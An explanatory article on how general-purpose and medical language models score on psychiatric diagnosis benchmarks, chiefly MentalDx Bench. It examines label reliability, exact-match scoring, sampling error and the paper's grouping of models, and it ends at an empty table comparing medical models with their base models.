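# General-purpose and medical language models on psychiatric diagnosis benchmarks: what the comparisons show and where they mislead

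## How a psychiatric diagnosis benchmark compares language models

A psychiatric diagnosis benchmark is a fixed set of written cases, each with a diagnosis that counts as correct. Researchers give the cases to a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) and count how often its diagnosis matches. Every model gets the same cases, so researchers can rank the models by their counts. Since 2025, several research groups have used such rankings to compare general-purpose models, which are trained for any task, with medical models, which are trained further on medical text, questions or records. In most of these comparisons, the best general-purpose models have scored higher than the medical models.

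How useful such a ranking is to a doctor or hospital depends on details the headline percentage leaves out: who supplied the correct diagnoses, what form the model's answers had to take, what counted as a match, and how many cases there were.

### One case, start to finish

*MentalSeek-Dx* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MentalDx Bench, a benchmark built from 712 de-identified hospital records, and prints one record in full. The patient is a 39-year-old woman whose mother has brought her to hospital. For six days her mood has been low and she has slept about five hours a night. This is her fourth admission. She has no hallucinations or thoughts of suicide. Two relatives have had depression and one has bipolar disorder. Her physical examination is unremarkable. At interview she is calm, oriented and friendly, but shows little emotion (flat affect).

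The model receives a prompt containing this record and instructions to choose one of 16 broad categories and one of 76 specific disorders. It must return both in a fixed format that a script can read. The reference diagnosis, which the benchmark counts as correct, is recurrent depressive disorder (code 6A71), in the mood disorders category.

Sun and colleagues print two models' attempts. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model, answered bipolar type II disorder. Its written reasoning supposes that the woman may have had hypomania (a milder form of mania) in the past, for which the record offers nothing except a relative's illness. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model, reasoned its way to a single episode of depression, code 6A70, and passed over the earlier admissions. (The answer line printed beneath that reasoning gives bipolar type II instead, identical to the other model's, which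 looks like a copying slip in the paper. Both codes are wrong.)

A script then compares the answers with the reference, character by character. Each model scores on the category and fails on the disorder. Averaged over all $N$ cases, this gives category accuracy and disorder accuracy:

$$\text{disorder accuracy} = \frac{\text{cases where the predicted disorder equals the reference}}{N}$$

Exact matching takes little work and gives an unambiguous score, but it treats all wrong diagnoses as equally wrong. Mistaking recurrent depression for a first episode lowers a model's score as much as mistaking it for bipolar disorder, although the second error would point a doctor towards different drugs.

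The case also shows how much can depend on the reference itself. The printed record doesn't give the reason for the first three admissions, and six days of low mood is short of the two weeks that ICD-11, the manual these codes come from, requires for a depressive episode. Sun and colleagues treat the earlier admissions as being for depression. They may well be right, but a reader with only the printed text has to guess.

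Other research groups have built each of these parts differently. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) uses notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital and lets models answer in a free paragraph. A second language model, called the judge model, extracts the diagnostic code from each answer, and the researchers check it at three levels: the full code (F32.1, a moderate depressive episode), the three-character family (F32) and the broad group (F30–F39, mood disorders). In *MentalBench* (2026), every case is synthetic and comes with four answer options. When a patient can have several diagnoses at once, researchers need both sensitivity, the share of the patient's actual diagnoses that the model finds, and positive predictive value, the share of the model's diagnoses that are correct.

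These choices change the scores considerably, whichever model is tested. Random guessing averages 25% on questions with four options and one right answer, but about 1% when the answer must be picked from a list of 76 disorders. Readers therefore can't tell which model is better from a 70% on one benchmark and a 60% on another.

### Where the diagnoses come from

Two manuals supply nearly all the reference diagnoses. The first is the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, whose current version, DSM-5-TR, is a 2022 revision of the fifth edition. The second is the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases*, which covers all of medicine. Its eleventh revision is ICD-11, but some hospital datasets, including the Romanian one, still use ICD-10 codes.

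The DSM-5 and ICD-11 both define a disorder through criteria: which symptoms, how many of them, for how long, with what effect on the person's life, and which other explanations a clinician has to exclude. *MentalBench* turns the DSM-5 criteria for 23 disorders into explicit rules. For example, schizoaffective disorder and major depression can both combine low mood with psychosis, and the rule for telling them apart is whether the psychotic symptoms have persisted for at least two weeks without the mood disturbance. The ICD-11 entries list essential features and the boundaries with neighbouring conditions. The two manuals don't match entirely. Mixed depressive and anxiety disorder, for instance, has an ICD-11 code but no counterpart among the DSM-5 disorders.

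Hardly any of these criteria refer to a laboratory test. In much of medicine, a blood test or scan gives fairly direct evidence of the disease, but Presacan and colleagues point out that psychiatrists interpret behaviour, symptoms and patients' own reports. Psychiatrists use tests mostly to rule out other conditions, such as a brain tumour or epilepsy that could explain an apparent psychosis.

Psychiatry looks like a natural subject for language models in large part because much of its evidence is already in words. But the words in a hospital record come from a clinician. Whoever wrote "flat affect" had watched the patient's face and made a judgement. The model starts from that judgement, which spares it some of the hardest work. The text also loses demeanour and tone of voice, as Sun and colleagues concede.

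### The kinds of model

Two labels cause most of the confusion in this literature. "Open-weight" describes access: anyone can download the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and run it on their own machines. "Medical" describes training. A model can be both, either or neither:

| | Medical | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Google's MedGemma-27B | Meta's Llama 3.3 70B |
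| Closed | Google's Med-PaLM 2 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 |

Whether a model is open-weight matters to hospitals, because they can run an open-weight model on their own computers and keep patient records in the building. But an open-weight model isn't necessarily a medical one. Sun and colleagues list OpenAI's two gpt-oss models under "medical-specific" models, although both are general-purpose models with open weights. They have the two highest scores in that group, so the group's best result doesn't show how well medical models perform.

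Model size is usually measured in billions of parameters, so a 7B model has about seven billion. Frontier models are the strongest general-purpose models at the time of a test. Users can usually reach them only through the maker's own service, and the makers usually don't disclose parameter counts. A reasoning model is one whose developers have trained it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Both general-purpose and medical models can be reasoning models, whatever their size or availability. When a closed frontier model that reasons at length beats a 7B medical model that anyone can download, the two differ at least in size, availability and reasoning, as well as in medical training, and a reader cannot tell from the score alone which difference explains the result.

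### How developers make a medical model

Developers usually make a medical model by taking a general-purpose model, called the base model, and training it further with one or more of three methods. In further pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in medical writing, the same task that was used to train the base model on general text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

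Sun and colleagues built a medical model, MentalSeek-Dx, alongside their benchmark. They started from the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, a general-purpose open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without further pretraining. The team took 15,000 cases from a medical centre, none of which appear in the benchmark, and used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to assign each a category and a disorder. DeepSeek-R1 then rewrote each record to fit the criteria for that disorder, deleting symptoms that did not belong and inventing core criteria that were missing. Fine-tuning used 14,093 of the rewritten records, with worked reasoning in three steps: sort the symptoms into a category, list candidate disorders, and compare the candidates against the criteria.

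For reinforcement learning the model wrote eight answers to each case, and each answer earned a reward with three parts:

$$R = \alpha_1 R_{\text{category}} + \alpha_2 R_{\text{list}} + \alpha_3 R_{\text{diagnosis}}$$

The category and the final diagnosis each score 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The list of candidates scores 1 if the right disorder is first, 0.75 if it is second, 0.5 if third, 0.25 if fourth and 0 if it is lower or missing. Early in training, the weights $\alpha$ make the category count twice as much as the candidate list or the final diagnosis (2:1:1). By the end, the final diagnosis counts twice as much as either of the other two (1:1:2). Training then shifts the model towards whichever of the eight answers score above the group's average.

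The training cases are tidier than real patients, and a language model assigned their diagnoses. The cleanest way to find out whether training on them helps is to test a same-base pair, meaning the medical model and its own base model, on the same cases, so that differences in size and starting point don't affect the comparison.

### When psychiatrists disagree

The amount of label noise in a benchmark, meaning errors in its reference diagnoses, depends on where the labels came from. The labels were weak in *Evaluation of large language models on mental health*, in which Xu, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on Reddit posts. Crowd workers had labelled one set of posts, and the other set came from two forums, one about suicide and one about depression. No clinician had diagnosed any of the writers. For MentalDx Bench, two senior psychiatrists labelled every record independently and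 settled their differences in consensus meetings. The team also excluded records with several diagnoses or an ambiguous conclusion, which made the labels cleaner but also made the cases easier to diagnose.

Raw percentages of agreement can flatter the people who agree. If two psychiatrists each call almost every patient depressed, they will agree most of the time whatever they base it on. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

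$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In a study by Presacan and colleagues, two psychiatrists judged whether each of 1,048 notes held enough information for a diagnosis, and they agreed on 90.4% of them. But each said yes to about 86% of the notes, so they would have agreed on about 76% by chance alone, and kappa was only 0.593.

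The best-known figures for psychiatric diagnosis come from the trials that preceded DSM-5. Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, had two clinicians interview the same patient on separate occasions at 11 academic centres. Neither knew of any previous diagnosis, and both interviewed in their usual way before completing a checklist of symptoms. The trials used the intraclass kappa, a close relative of Cohen's that treats the two clinicians as interchangeable. For adults it came out as follows:

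| Diagnosis | Kappa | 95% confidence interval | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.59–0.75 | 2 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34–0.59 | 2 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.20–0.35 | 4 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02–0.36 | 1 |

A kappa of 0.28 is easier to understand as a probability. If a share $p$ of a clinic's patients get a diagnosis, the chance that one clinician makes it when the other has is $p + \kappa(1-p)$. With 30% of patients diagnosed, roughly the average across the four depression sites, the chance is 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.70, or about one half. For PTSD, at the rates in its two clinics, it is about four in five.

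Regier and colleagues attribute the low values for depression and anxiety to the variety of patients who meet the criteria and to the other disorders these patients often have. One clinician may diagnose a patient with depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and PTSD, while another diagnoses only PTSD and considers all the symptoms explained. Agreement also depends on the interview, and the 0.28 for depression reflects ordinary clinical interviewing more than the disorder itself. Agreement is much higher when a computer-assisted interview standardises the questions. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports a kappa of 0.77 for major depression and 0.71 for generalised anxiety.

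The field trials' 0.28 is not a ceiling for a benchmark, because clinicians in the trials could disagree after hearing different things from the patient, whereas psychiatrists who label a benchmark all read the same text. On the Romanian notes, the two psychiatrists agreed on the full diagnostic code in 79.9% of the cases that both thought sufficient, and on the broad group in 89.5%. Agreement was 92.4% for moderate recurrent depression but 36.7% for unspecified acute and transient psychotic disorder. These percentages are not corrected for chance. Labels made from a shared text can be consistent and still be wrong about the patient, if another interviewer would have written a different text.

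Even so, the psychiatrists' disagreement limits what an accuracy score can mean. If one of the two Romanian psychiatrists were the reference, the other would score 79.9%. A model scoring 80% would then do about as well as a colleague, and it would be odd to call the remaining 20% mistakes. Presacan and colleagues reduce the problem by having a senior psychiatrist decide the disputed cases, and they treat diagnostic accuracy as a secondary result because of the disagreement.

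Errors in the reference diagnoses also shrink the measured differences between models. If a tenth of the references are wrong and the models' errors are independent of the clinicians', true accuracies of 90% and 80% will be measured as roughly 81% and 72%. Real errors are probably less independent, because a model that has learned the habits of the clinicians who wrote the labels can repeat their mistakes and be scored as correct. A very high score therefore doesn't prove that a model diagnoses very well.

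### How much of a gap is luck

Even with perfect labels, a different draw of patients would have given a different score. For an accuracy $p$ on $N$ cases, the standard error, the typical size of that wobble, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

and about 95% of the time the score will land within two standard errors of the value that an unlimited supply of similar cases would give.

*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) turned MentalDx Bench records into simulated patients and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra interview and diagnose 81 of them. The system named the exact code first in 60.5% of cases with added tools and instructions, compared with 51.9% with a plain prompt. The standard error of the higher figure is √(0.605 × 0.395 / 81), or 5.4 percentage points. With 712 cases and the same accuracy, it would have been 1.8 points.

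The 8.6-point gap is a difference of seven patients, 49 against 42. If the scores are treated as two independent samples, they differ by only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference, which could easily be chance. But both versions faced the same 81 patients, so it is better to compare them on the patients that only one version got right. A split of seven to none on those patients would be hard to attribute to chance, while 17 to ten would be unremarkable. Readers can't tell which of these happened when a paper reports only the two percentages.

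The formula accounts only for chance variation in which cases were sampled. It does not account for label noise or contamination (test cases appearing in a model's training data). Contamination can raise a score no matter how many cases the benchmark includes.

### How old the tested models are

Published tests lag behind model releases. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* (Lokadjaja, Kho and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 journal studies published by October 2025, and 24 of them included GPT-4, which OpenAI released in early 2023. Only 13 studies checked a model against clinicians' assessments on real patient data. The 2026 benchmarks use newer models. The newest in MentalDx Bench, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.1, date from September to November 2025, and Presacan and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in spring 2026.

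The most recent psychiatric comparison, *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, November 2026), tests models one generation newer. The models interviewed 345 simulated patients and then diagnosed them. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the correct diagnosis in 69.6% to 77.4% of interviews, and two open-weight general-purpose models did so in 41% to 51%. The researchers ran everything twice, with a different language model playing the patient and judging the interview each time. GPT-5.4 beat Gemini 3.8 Flash by three points in one run and lost to it by four in the other, so the order of those two is uncertain.

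By December 2026 the leading companies were already selling newer flagship models (GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4). Few, if any, psychiatric diagnosis scores are available for these. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) covers an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, but it audits the mental health advice that models give and does not test diagnosis. For example, it measures how often models recommend seeing a professional, which Claude Fable 5 did in 79.4% of responses.

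The closest evidence of how much newer models have improved comes from a broader clinical benchmark, *KlinikeBench* (2026). GPT-5.1 reached the right diagnosis in 73.9% of its 333 tasks and GPT-6 Astra in 87.4%, a gap several times the standard error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.3% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 87.4%. Accuracy may have improved less in psychiatry, because its labels are noisier and its categories overlap more. Still, a psychiatric score for GPT-5.1 probably understates the accuracy of the models a hospital could buy a year later. Comparisons within one model generation, such as between two models built on the same base or between two answer formats for the same set of models, should stay useful longer than any ranking.

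## MentalDx Bench: eighteen models grouped by size on hospital records

Sun and colleagues, most of them based in Chongqing, China, released MentalDx Bench in February 2026 and presented it in July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The 39-year-old woman's record described earlier comes from this benchmark. The team ran 18 models on 712 hospital records and reported the scores in three groups: four "small" models, seven "large" ones and seven "medical-specific" ones.

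Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the right disorder most often, in 59.7% of cases. Average disorder accuracy was 48.0% for the large group, 35.3% for the medical group and 30.9% for the small group. These gaps don't isolate the effect of size or medical training, because the groups also differ in many other ways, and two of the seven "medical-specific" models had no special medical training stage.

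### The records and their labels

The records come from the team's partner medical centres. Each contains the patient's main complaint, history of the illness, family history, physical examination, mental status examination and test results. The team excluded records with incomplete assessments or multiple diagnoses, so each remaining record has one disorder and one parent category.

Twelve psychiatrists labelled the records, with two assigned to each. Sun and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa above 0.8 but do not give the exact value or say whether it refers to the 16 categories or the 76 disorders. This is far above the 0.28 for major depression in the DSM-5 field trials, but higher agreement is expected when both psychiatrists read the same text and the team has removed the ambiguous cases.

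The team also balanced the sample so that common disorders would not dominate it, which produced a mix that few psychiatric wards have. The paper gives percentages for each category rather than patient numbers, but the numbers can be worked out because one set of category sizes fits the percentages and adds up to exactly 712. By this reckoning, the benchmark has 97 patients with mood disorders, 64 with schizophrenia or another primary psychotic disorder, 40 with obsessive-compulsive or related disorders and 35 with eating disorders.

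The mix of disorders affects the overall score. Mood and psychotic disorders account for a large part of inpatient psychiatry, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 61 of the 161 patients who had them, or 38%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, fifth overall, was right on 69, or 43%. The eight-patient difference is too small to show that gpt-oss-120b is better on such cases. But a hospital that mostly admits people with depression, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia shouldn't expect Claude to match its overall score of 59.7%, or assume that the overall ranking applies to its patients.

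### What the models scored

Each prompt included the list of possible diagnoses, and a script accepted only an exact match. Joint accuracy is the share of cases in which both the category and the disorder were right. The table shows all 18 models in order of disorder accuracy, with the group in which Sun and colleagues placed each one. (The differences quoted below come from unrounded scores.)

| Model | Group in the paper | Category accuracy (%) | Disorder accuracy (%) | Joint accuracy (%) |
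|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Large | 80.8 | 59.7 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Large | 78.4 | 55.2 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | Large | 81.2 | 54.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | Large | 83.1 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medical-specific | 75.8 | 52.5 | 50.0 |
| QwQ-32B | Small | 76.3 | 47.9 | 46.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medical-specific | 74.3 | 45.6 | 44.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | Large | 75.7 | 45.1 | 43.4 |
| Baichuan-M2 | Medical-specific | 64.6 | 44.4 | 41.7 |
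| MedGemma-27B | Medical-specific | 67.0 | 42.8 | 39.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | Medical-specific | 74.0 | 39.7 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Large | 70.6 | 35.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Large | 70.5 | 33.6 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Small | 58.7 | 31.0 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Small | 61.7 | 29.9 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Small | 47.5 | 14.7 | 11.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Medical-specific | 43.3 | 11.2 | 8.0 |
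| ClinicalGPT-R1 | Medical-specific | 36.1 | 10.5 | 6.5 |

Every model was much better at choosing the right category than the right disorder. Claude chose the right category for 575 patients but missed the disorder for 161 of them. Sun and colleagues attribute this pattern to a "paradigm misalignment," in which the models link symptom keywords directly to disease labels, while a psychiatrist forms several hypotheses and rules them out one at a time.

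The drop alone is weak evidence for that explanation. Anyone choosing among 76 options will make more mistakes than when choosing among 16, however they reason. The two psychiatrists who read the Romanian notes also agreed less on full codes than on broad groups (79.9% against 89.5%). Claude's 21-point drop is about twice theirs, but the patients and code lists were different, and no psychiatrist took the MentalDx test under the same conditions as the models.

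Factors other than the number of options also make a task hard. On *LingxiDiagBench*, another benchmark for Chinese psychiatric consultation and diagnosis, accuracy was 28.5% when models chose among only 12 diagnoses.

### Which differences in the ranking could be luck

A score near 55% on 712 cases has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Claude leads DeepSeek-R1 by 4.5 points, or 32 patients. If the two scores came from separate samples of patients, that lead would be 1.7 times the standard error of the difference, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

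Both models diagnosed the same patients, though, so the uncertainty in Claude's lead depends on how many patients exactly one of them got right. If that number is below 256, a 32-patient lead is more than two standard errors. The number would be about 350 if the models' mistakes were unrelated, but language models tend to get the same cases wrong. The true number is therefore probably a good deal lower, and Claude's lead is probably real. Counting these patients in the case-by-case answers would settle the question.

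The order below Claude is much less certain, and a new sample of records could easily rearrange the next four models. Only 19 patients separate DeepSeek-R1 in second place from gpt-oss-120b in fifth, with GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max in between. Qwen3-Max is ahead of gpt-oss-120b by one patient.

Running the same model again can also change its answers, and the published table has no error bars. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* for the conference version, Sun, ymyang and colleagues (2026) answered "yes" when asked whether they had reported statistics such as error bars and made clear whether the results came from a single run. Their explanation covers only the experimental setup and hyperparameters (training settings).

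### Where the mistakes are

The models scored very low in two categories. None identified more than five of the 20 patients with bodily distress disorder, a persistent and excessive preoccupation with physical symptoms. Claude identified three and GPT-5.1 identified one. Among the 13 patients with personality disorders, gpt-oss-120b did best with five, and Claude identified three.

Sun and colleagues cite bodily distress disorder as an example of the fine distinctions that models fail to make within a category. But their list of disorders (which prints 75 of the 76 entries) shows only one disorder in the bodily distress category and one in the personality category. A model that recognised either category would have nothing left to distinguish, which suggests that the errors in both are mostly failures to recognise the category. ICD-11's category boundaries may add to the difficulty. Hypochondriasis,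 which is easily confused with bodily distress disorder, belongs to the obsessive-compulsive category, so a model that mixes up the two gets both the category and the disorder wrong.

The records may be part of the problem with personality disorders, because the diagnosis depends on a stable pattern over many years and an admission record mostly describes the past few days or weeks. With 13 patients, one more correct answer raises a model's score by almost eight points, so we can learn very little from comparing models in this category.

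Only 27 of Claude's 287 mistakes were also on patients with bodily distress or personality disorders. The mood, substance use, neurocognitive and psychotic categories account for 189, or about two thirds. Each of these four contains many similar diagnoses. The list has seven mood disorders, for example, and distinguishing them often depends on earlier episodes or on how long the symptoms have lasted. The paper's criticism about fine distinctions has much better support in these four categories.

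### What psychiatrists found in 360 wrong answers

To find out why the models failed, Sun and colleagues took 20 wrong answers from each of the 18 models and had 12 psychiatrists classify them. The most common error was wrong inference (25%), in which the model identified the symptoms correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. In another 22%, the model listed possible diagnoses but did not pick the right one, and in 21% it overlooked symptoms.

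These results fit the claim that models reason poorly about diagnosis. But the review has several limits:

- Each psychiatrist assessed 30 answers. Since 12 times 30 is 360, it seems that only one person read each answer, so nobody can tell how often a second psychiatrist would have classified it the same way.
- The sample gives every model equal weight, although ClinicalGPT-R1 made 637 mistakes and Claude made 287. The paper doesn't break the results down by model, so they may describe the weaker models better than the ones a hospital would consider using.
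- The paper defines each type of error in a table, but symptom omission, one of the three most common, is missing from it.

In about 7% of the sampled errors, a mistyped character stopped the script from matching the answer to the correct diagnosis. If that rate held for Claude, these errors would account for about 20 patients, or 2.8 points of disorder accuracy, which is as large as the gap between second and fifth place. Weaker models probably make more of these errors, so the effect on Claude may be smaller.

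Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, call exact matching "impractical" for medical answers because the same condition can have several names, so they used GPT-4o to judge whether two answers meant the same thing. MentalDx Bench gives models a fixed list of diagnoses, which removes most of the naming problem but not the typing mistakes. Another 4% of the sampled errors were refusals to answer, though elsewhere the paper gives a count of eight, which would be about 2%.

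None of the defined error types covers a case where the model is right and the reference diagnosis is wrong. One of the paper's examples may be such a case. A 31-year-old woman had been speaking nonsensically and behaving in a disorganised way for about two weeks. She heard voices commenting on her and had paranoid delusions. Claude diagnosed schizophrenia, which Sun and colleagues present as a mistake caused by shallow pattern matching. They favour acute and transient psychotic disorder, the diagnosis given by MentalSeek-Dx, which they trained. Their clinical argument is good, because the criteria they use for schizophrenia require at least a month of symptoms. But the record's reference diagnosis is schizophrenia, so under the benchmark's rules Claude was right and MentalSeek-Dx was wrong.

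The printed label may be a typesetting error. However, the paper prints only two records in full, and the other also comes with a mismatch between gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and its final answer. These two mismatches in the figures are a good reason for someone outside the team to check a sample of the released data, though they don't mean that many of the 712 labels are wrong.

### The right disorder in the wrong category

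Because every disorder on the list belongs to exactly one category, a correct disorder code also determines the correct category. A model that answered consistently would therefore have equal disorder accuracy and joint accuracy. Any gap between them counts contradictory answers:

$$\text{disorder accuracy} - \text{joint accuracy} = \frac{\text{cases with the right disorder but the wrong category}}{N}$$

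The strongest models rarely gave the wrong category when they had the disorder right. Qwen3-Max did so for only 4 of the 375 patients whose disorder it identified correctly. The count was 34 of 221 for Qwen3-32B and 29 of 75, more than a third, for ClinicalGPT-R1.

If a psychiatrist wrote "recurrent depressive disorder" but filed it under anxiety disorders, that would be a clerical error, which a simple script could correct by looking up the code. The gap therefore measures how reliably a model produces a coherent structured answer. This skill matters in hospital software, but it is different from diagnosis, and the category scores mix the two. ClinicalGPT-R1's 36.1% category accuracy would probably be higher if a script had taken the category from the disorder code.

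The paper describes two different procedures, so it is unclear how these contradictions arose. In the main text, the model receives the list and predicts one category and one disorder, and the printed answers contain both. In the appendix, the model first names one or more suspected categories and then answers a separate yes-or-no question about each disorder in them. Some disagreement would be unsurprising if the researchers asked for the category and the disorder separately, but contradictions within a single answer would be more worrying.

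Joint accuracy also helps estimate how well the models distinguish individual disorders. A model that always chose the right category and then picked a disorder within it at random would get about 23% of disorders right, given the number of disorders and patients in each category. When Claude chose the right category, it also chose the right disorder 72% of the time, compared with 23% for Qwen2.5-7B, 19% for HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and 18% for ClinicalGPT-R1. The comparison with chance is rough, because guessing is easier in some categories than in others and each model gets a different set of categories right. Still, the three 7B models seem to have had little ability to tell neighbouring disorders apart, at least in this format.

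### What the three groups contain

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirms that the two gpt-oss models don't belong in the medical group. OpenAI trained these open-weight reasoning models on text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, then on problems from coding, mathematics, science and other fields. The card mentions no separate medical stage, but it reports good results on HealthBench, a test built from health conversations, which may be why Sun and colleagues put them with the medical models. The same passage warns that the gpt-oss models are "not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of disease."

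Without these two models, its top scorers, the medical group's mean disorder accuracy drops from 35.3% to 29.7%, just under the small group's 30.9%:

| Group | Models | Mean disorder accuracy (%) | Median disorder accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 30.9 | 30.5 |
| Large | 7 | 48.0 | 52.7 |
| Medical-specific, as published | 7 | 35.3 | 42.8 |
| Medical-specific, without gpt-oss | 5 | 29.7 | 39.7 |

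Category accuracy changes in the same way. The medical group's published mean is 62.2%, slightly above the small group's 61.0%, but it drops to 57.0% without the gpt-oss models.

The published grouping puts medical models above small general-purpose ones, and correcting the mistake reverses the order. The corrected order is just as fragile, so it doesn't show that medical models are worse. Without QwQ-32B, the small group's mean falls to 25.2% and the medical group is ahead again. The medical group has the higher median throughout. With four or five models in a group, one or two unusual scores can move the mean by several points, and the medical group has two very low scores from its 7B models.

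Comparing models of similar size is more informative, although there are only a few at each size. At 7B, both medical models scored below the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. At around 30B, the medical models MedGemma-27B (42.8%) and Baichuan-M2 32B (44.4%) scored above Qwen3-32B (31.0%) but below QwQ-32B (47.9%), both general-purpose models. At around 70B, the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-72B (39.7%) scored above the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Whether medical models score higher than general-purpose ones therefore depends on the size and on which general-purpose model they are compared with.

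### Why size explains less than the labels suggest

The models are labeled "small" or "large", although Anthropic and OpenAI haven't disclosed the sizes of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Both probably have more than 32 billion parameters, but nobody outside the companies can use these two models to work out how accuracy grows with size.

Even a published size can mean either the total number of parameters or the number active at a time. Dense models, such as the Qwen2.5 models tested here, use every parameter to process each piece of text. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. At each such step, gpt-oss-120b uses 4 of its 128 experts. According to OpenAI, it has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active at a time. The figures for gpt-oss-20b are 20.9 billion and 3.6 billion.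 The total largely determines how much memory a hospital's computer needs, and the active count determines how much computation each word takes.

Accuracy does not consistently rise with either total or active parameters. Both gpt-oss models have fewer active parameters than Qwen2.5-7B, yet they scored 52.5% and 45.6%, compared with its 14.7%. By total parameters, gpt-oss-20b is less than a third the size of Qwen2.5-72B, and it scored 12 percentage points higher. DeepSeek-R1 is grouped with the large models and has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion are active at a time. That is not many more than in QwQ-32B, which is grouped with the small models.

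The three Qwen2.5 models give the clearest evidence about size because they belong to one family and one generation. Disorder accuracy rose from 14.7% at 7B to 29.9% at 14B, but only to 33.6% at 72B. The second gain amounts to 26 patients, and chance could explain it. Category accuracy rose more steadily, from 47.5% to 61.7% to 70.5%. In this family, size clearly helps up to 14B. Above that, it may help models recognise the type of illness more than the exact disorder.

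Newer models also tend to score higher, whatever their size. The two large models from 2024, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, average 34.6%, while the five large models from 2025 average 53.4%. Both 2024 models scored lower than QwQ-32B, which is in the small group. Much of the large group's advantage over the small group therefore comes from models that are newer as well as bigger.

#### Reasoning at the same size

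QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B are both Alibaba models with about 32 billion parameters. QwQ-32B identified the correct disorder in 341 patients and Qwen3-32B in 221. This gap of 17 percentage points is six to seven times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Reasoning may be a factor. Alibaba used reinforcement learning to train QwQ-32B specifically to reason (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026). Qwen3-32B can also reason at length, but the user can turn this off. When it is off, the software inserts an empty reasoning section, and the model has learned to answer directly after it (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026).

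Sun and colleagues do not report whether they ran Qwen3-32B with thinking on or off, but their results look more like those of a model with thinking off. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-32B beat QwQ-32B on 17 of 23 benchmarks with thinking on, and performed about as well as Qwen2.5-72B on general tasks with thinking off. On MentalDx Bench, it scored far below QwQ-32B and close to Qwen2.5-72B. If the setting explains this, it made as much difference as the gap between first and tenth place in the table.

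Another possible explanation is that some of Qwen3-32B's low score comes from trouble with the answer format, whether or not thinking was on. The model often contradicted itself about the category, and its category accuracy was lower than that of the older and smaller Qwen2.5-14B. It identified only one of the 64 patients with psychotic disorders. Running it again with thinking on and with it off would show which explanation is right.

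Other reasoning models have similar settings. The gpt-oss models have three levels of reasoning effort, and OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 53.0% on HealthBench at the lowest level and 57.6% at the highest. The MentalDx paper doesn't give the level for these models either. A 4.6-point gain on MentalDx Bench would move gpt-oss-120b from fifth place to second.

The paper also doesn't specify which language the models read. The hospitals appear to be Chinese, but the printed examples are in English. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the training text as "mostly English", so records in Chinese could have put the gpt-oss models at a disadvantage against Alibaba's and DeepSeek's.

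### Medical models against their own base models

Same-base pairs remove several of these problems. The table contains one confirmed pair and two very likely ones.

The confirmed pair is ClinicalGPT-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *ClinicalGPT-R1* that they started from the instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 20,000 clinical records with worked reasoning, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning.

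The evidence for HuatuoGPT-o1 is less direct. Chen and colleagues describe an 8B and a 70B version, both built on Llama 3.1. MentalDx Bench tested a 7B and a 72B version. These sizes match Qwen2.5 models but no Llama 3.1 model, so both tested versions are almost certainly built on Qwen2.5.

| Medical model | Base model | Change in category accuracy | Change in disorder accuracy | Change in patients with the right disorder |
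|---|---|---|---|---|
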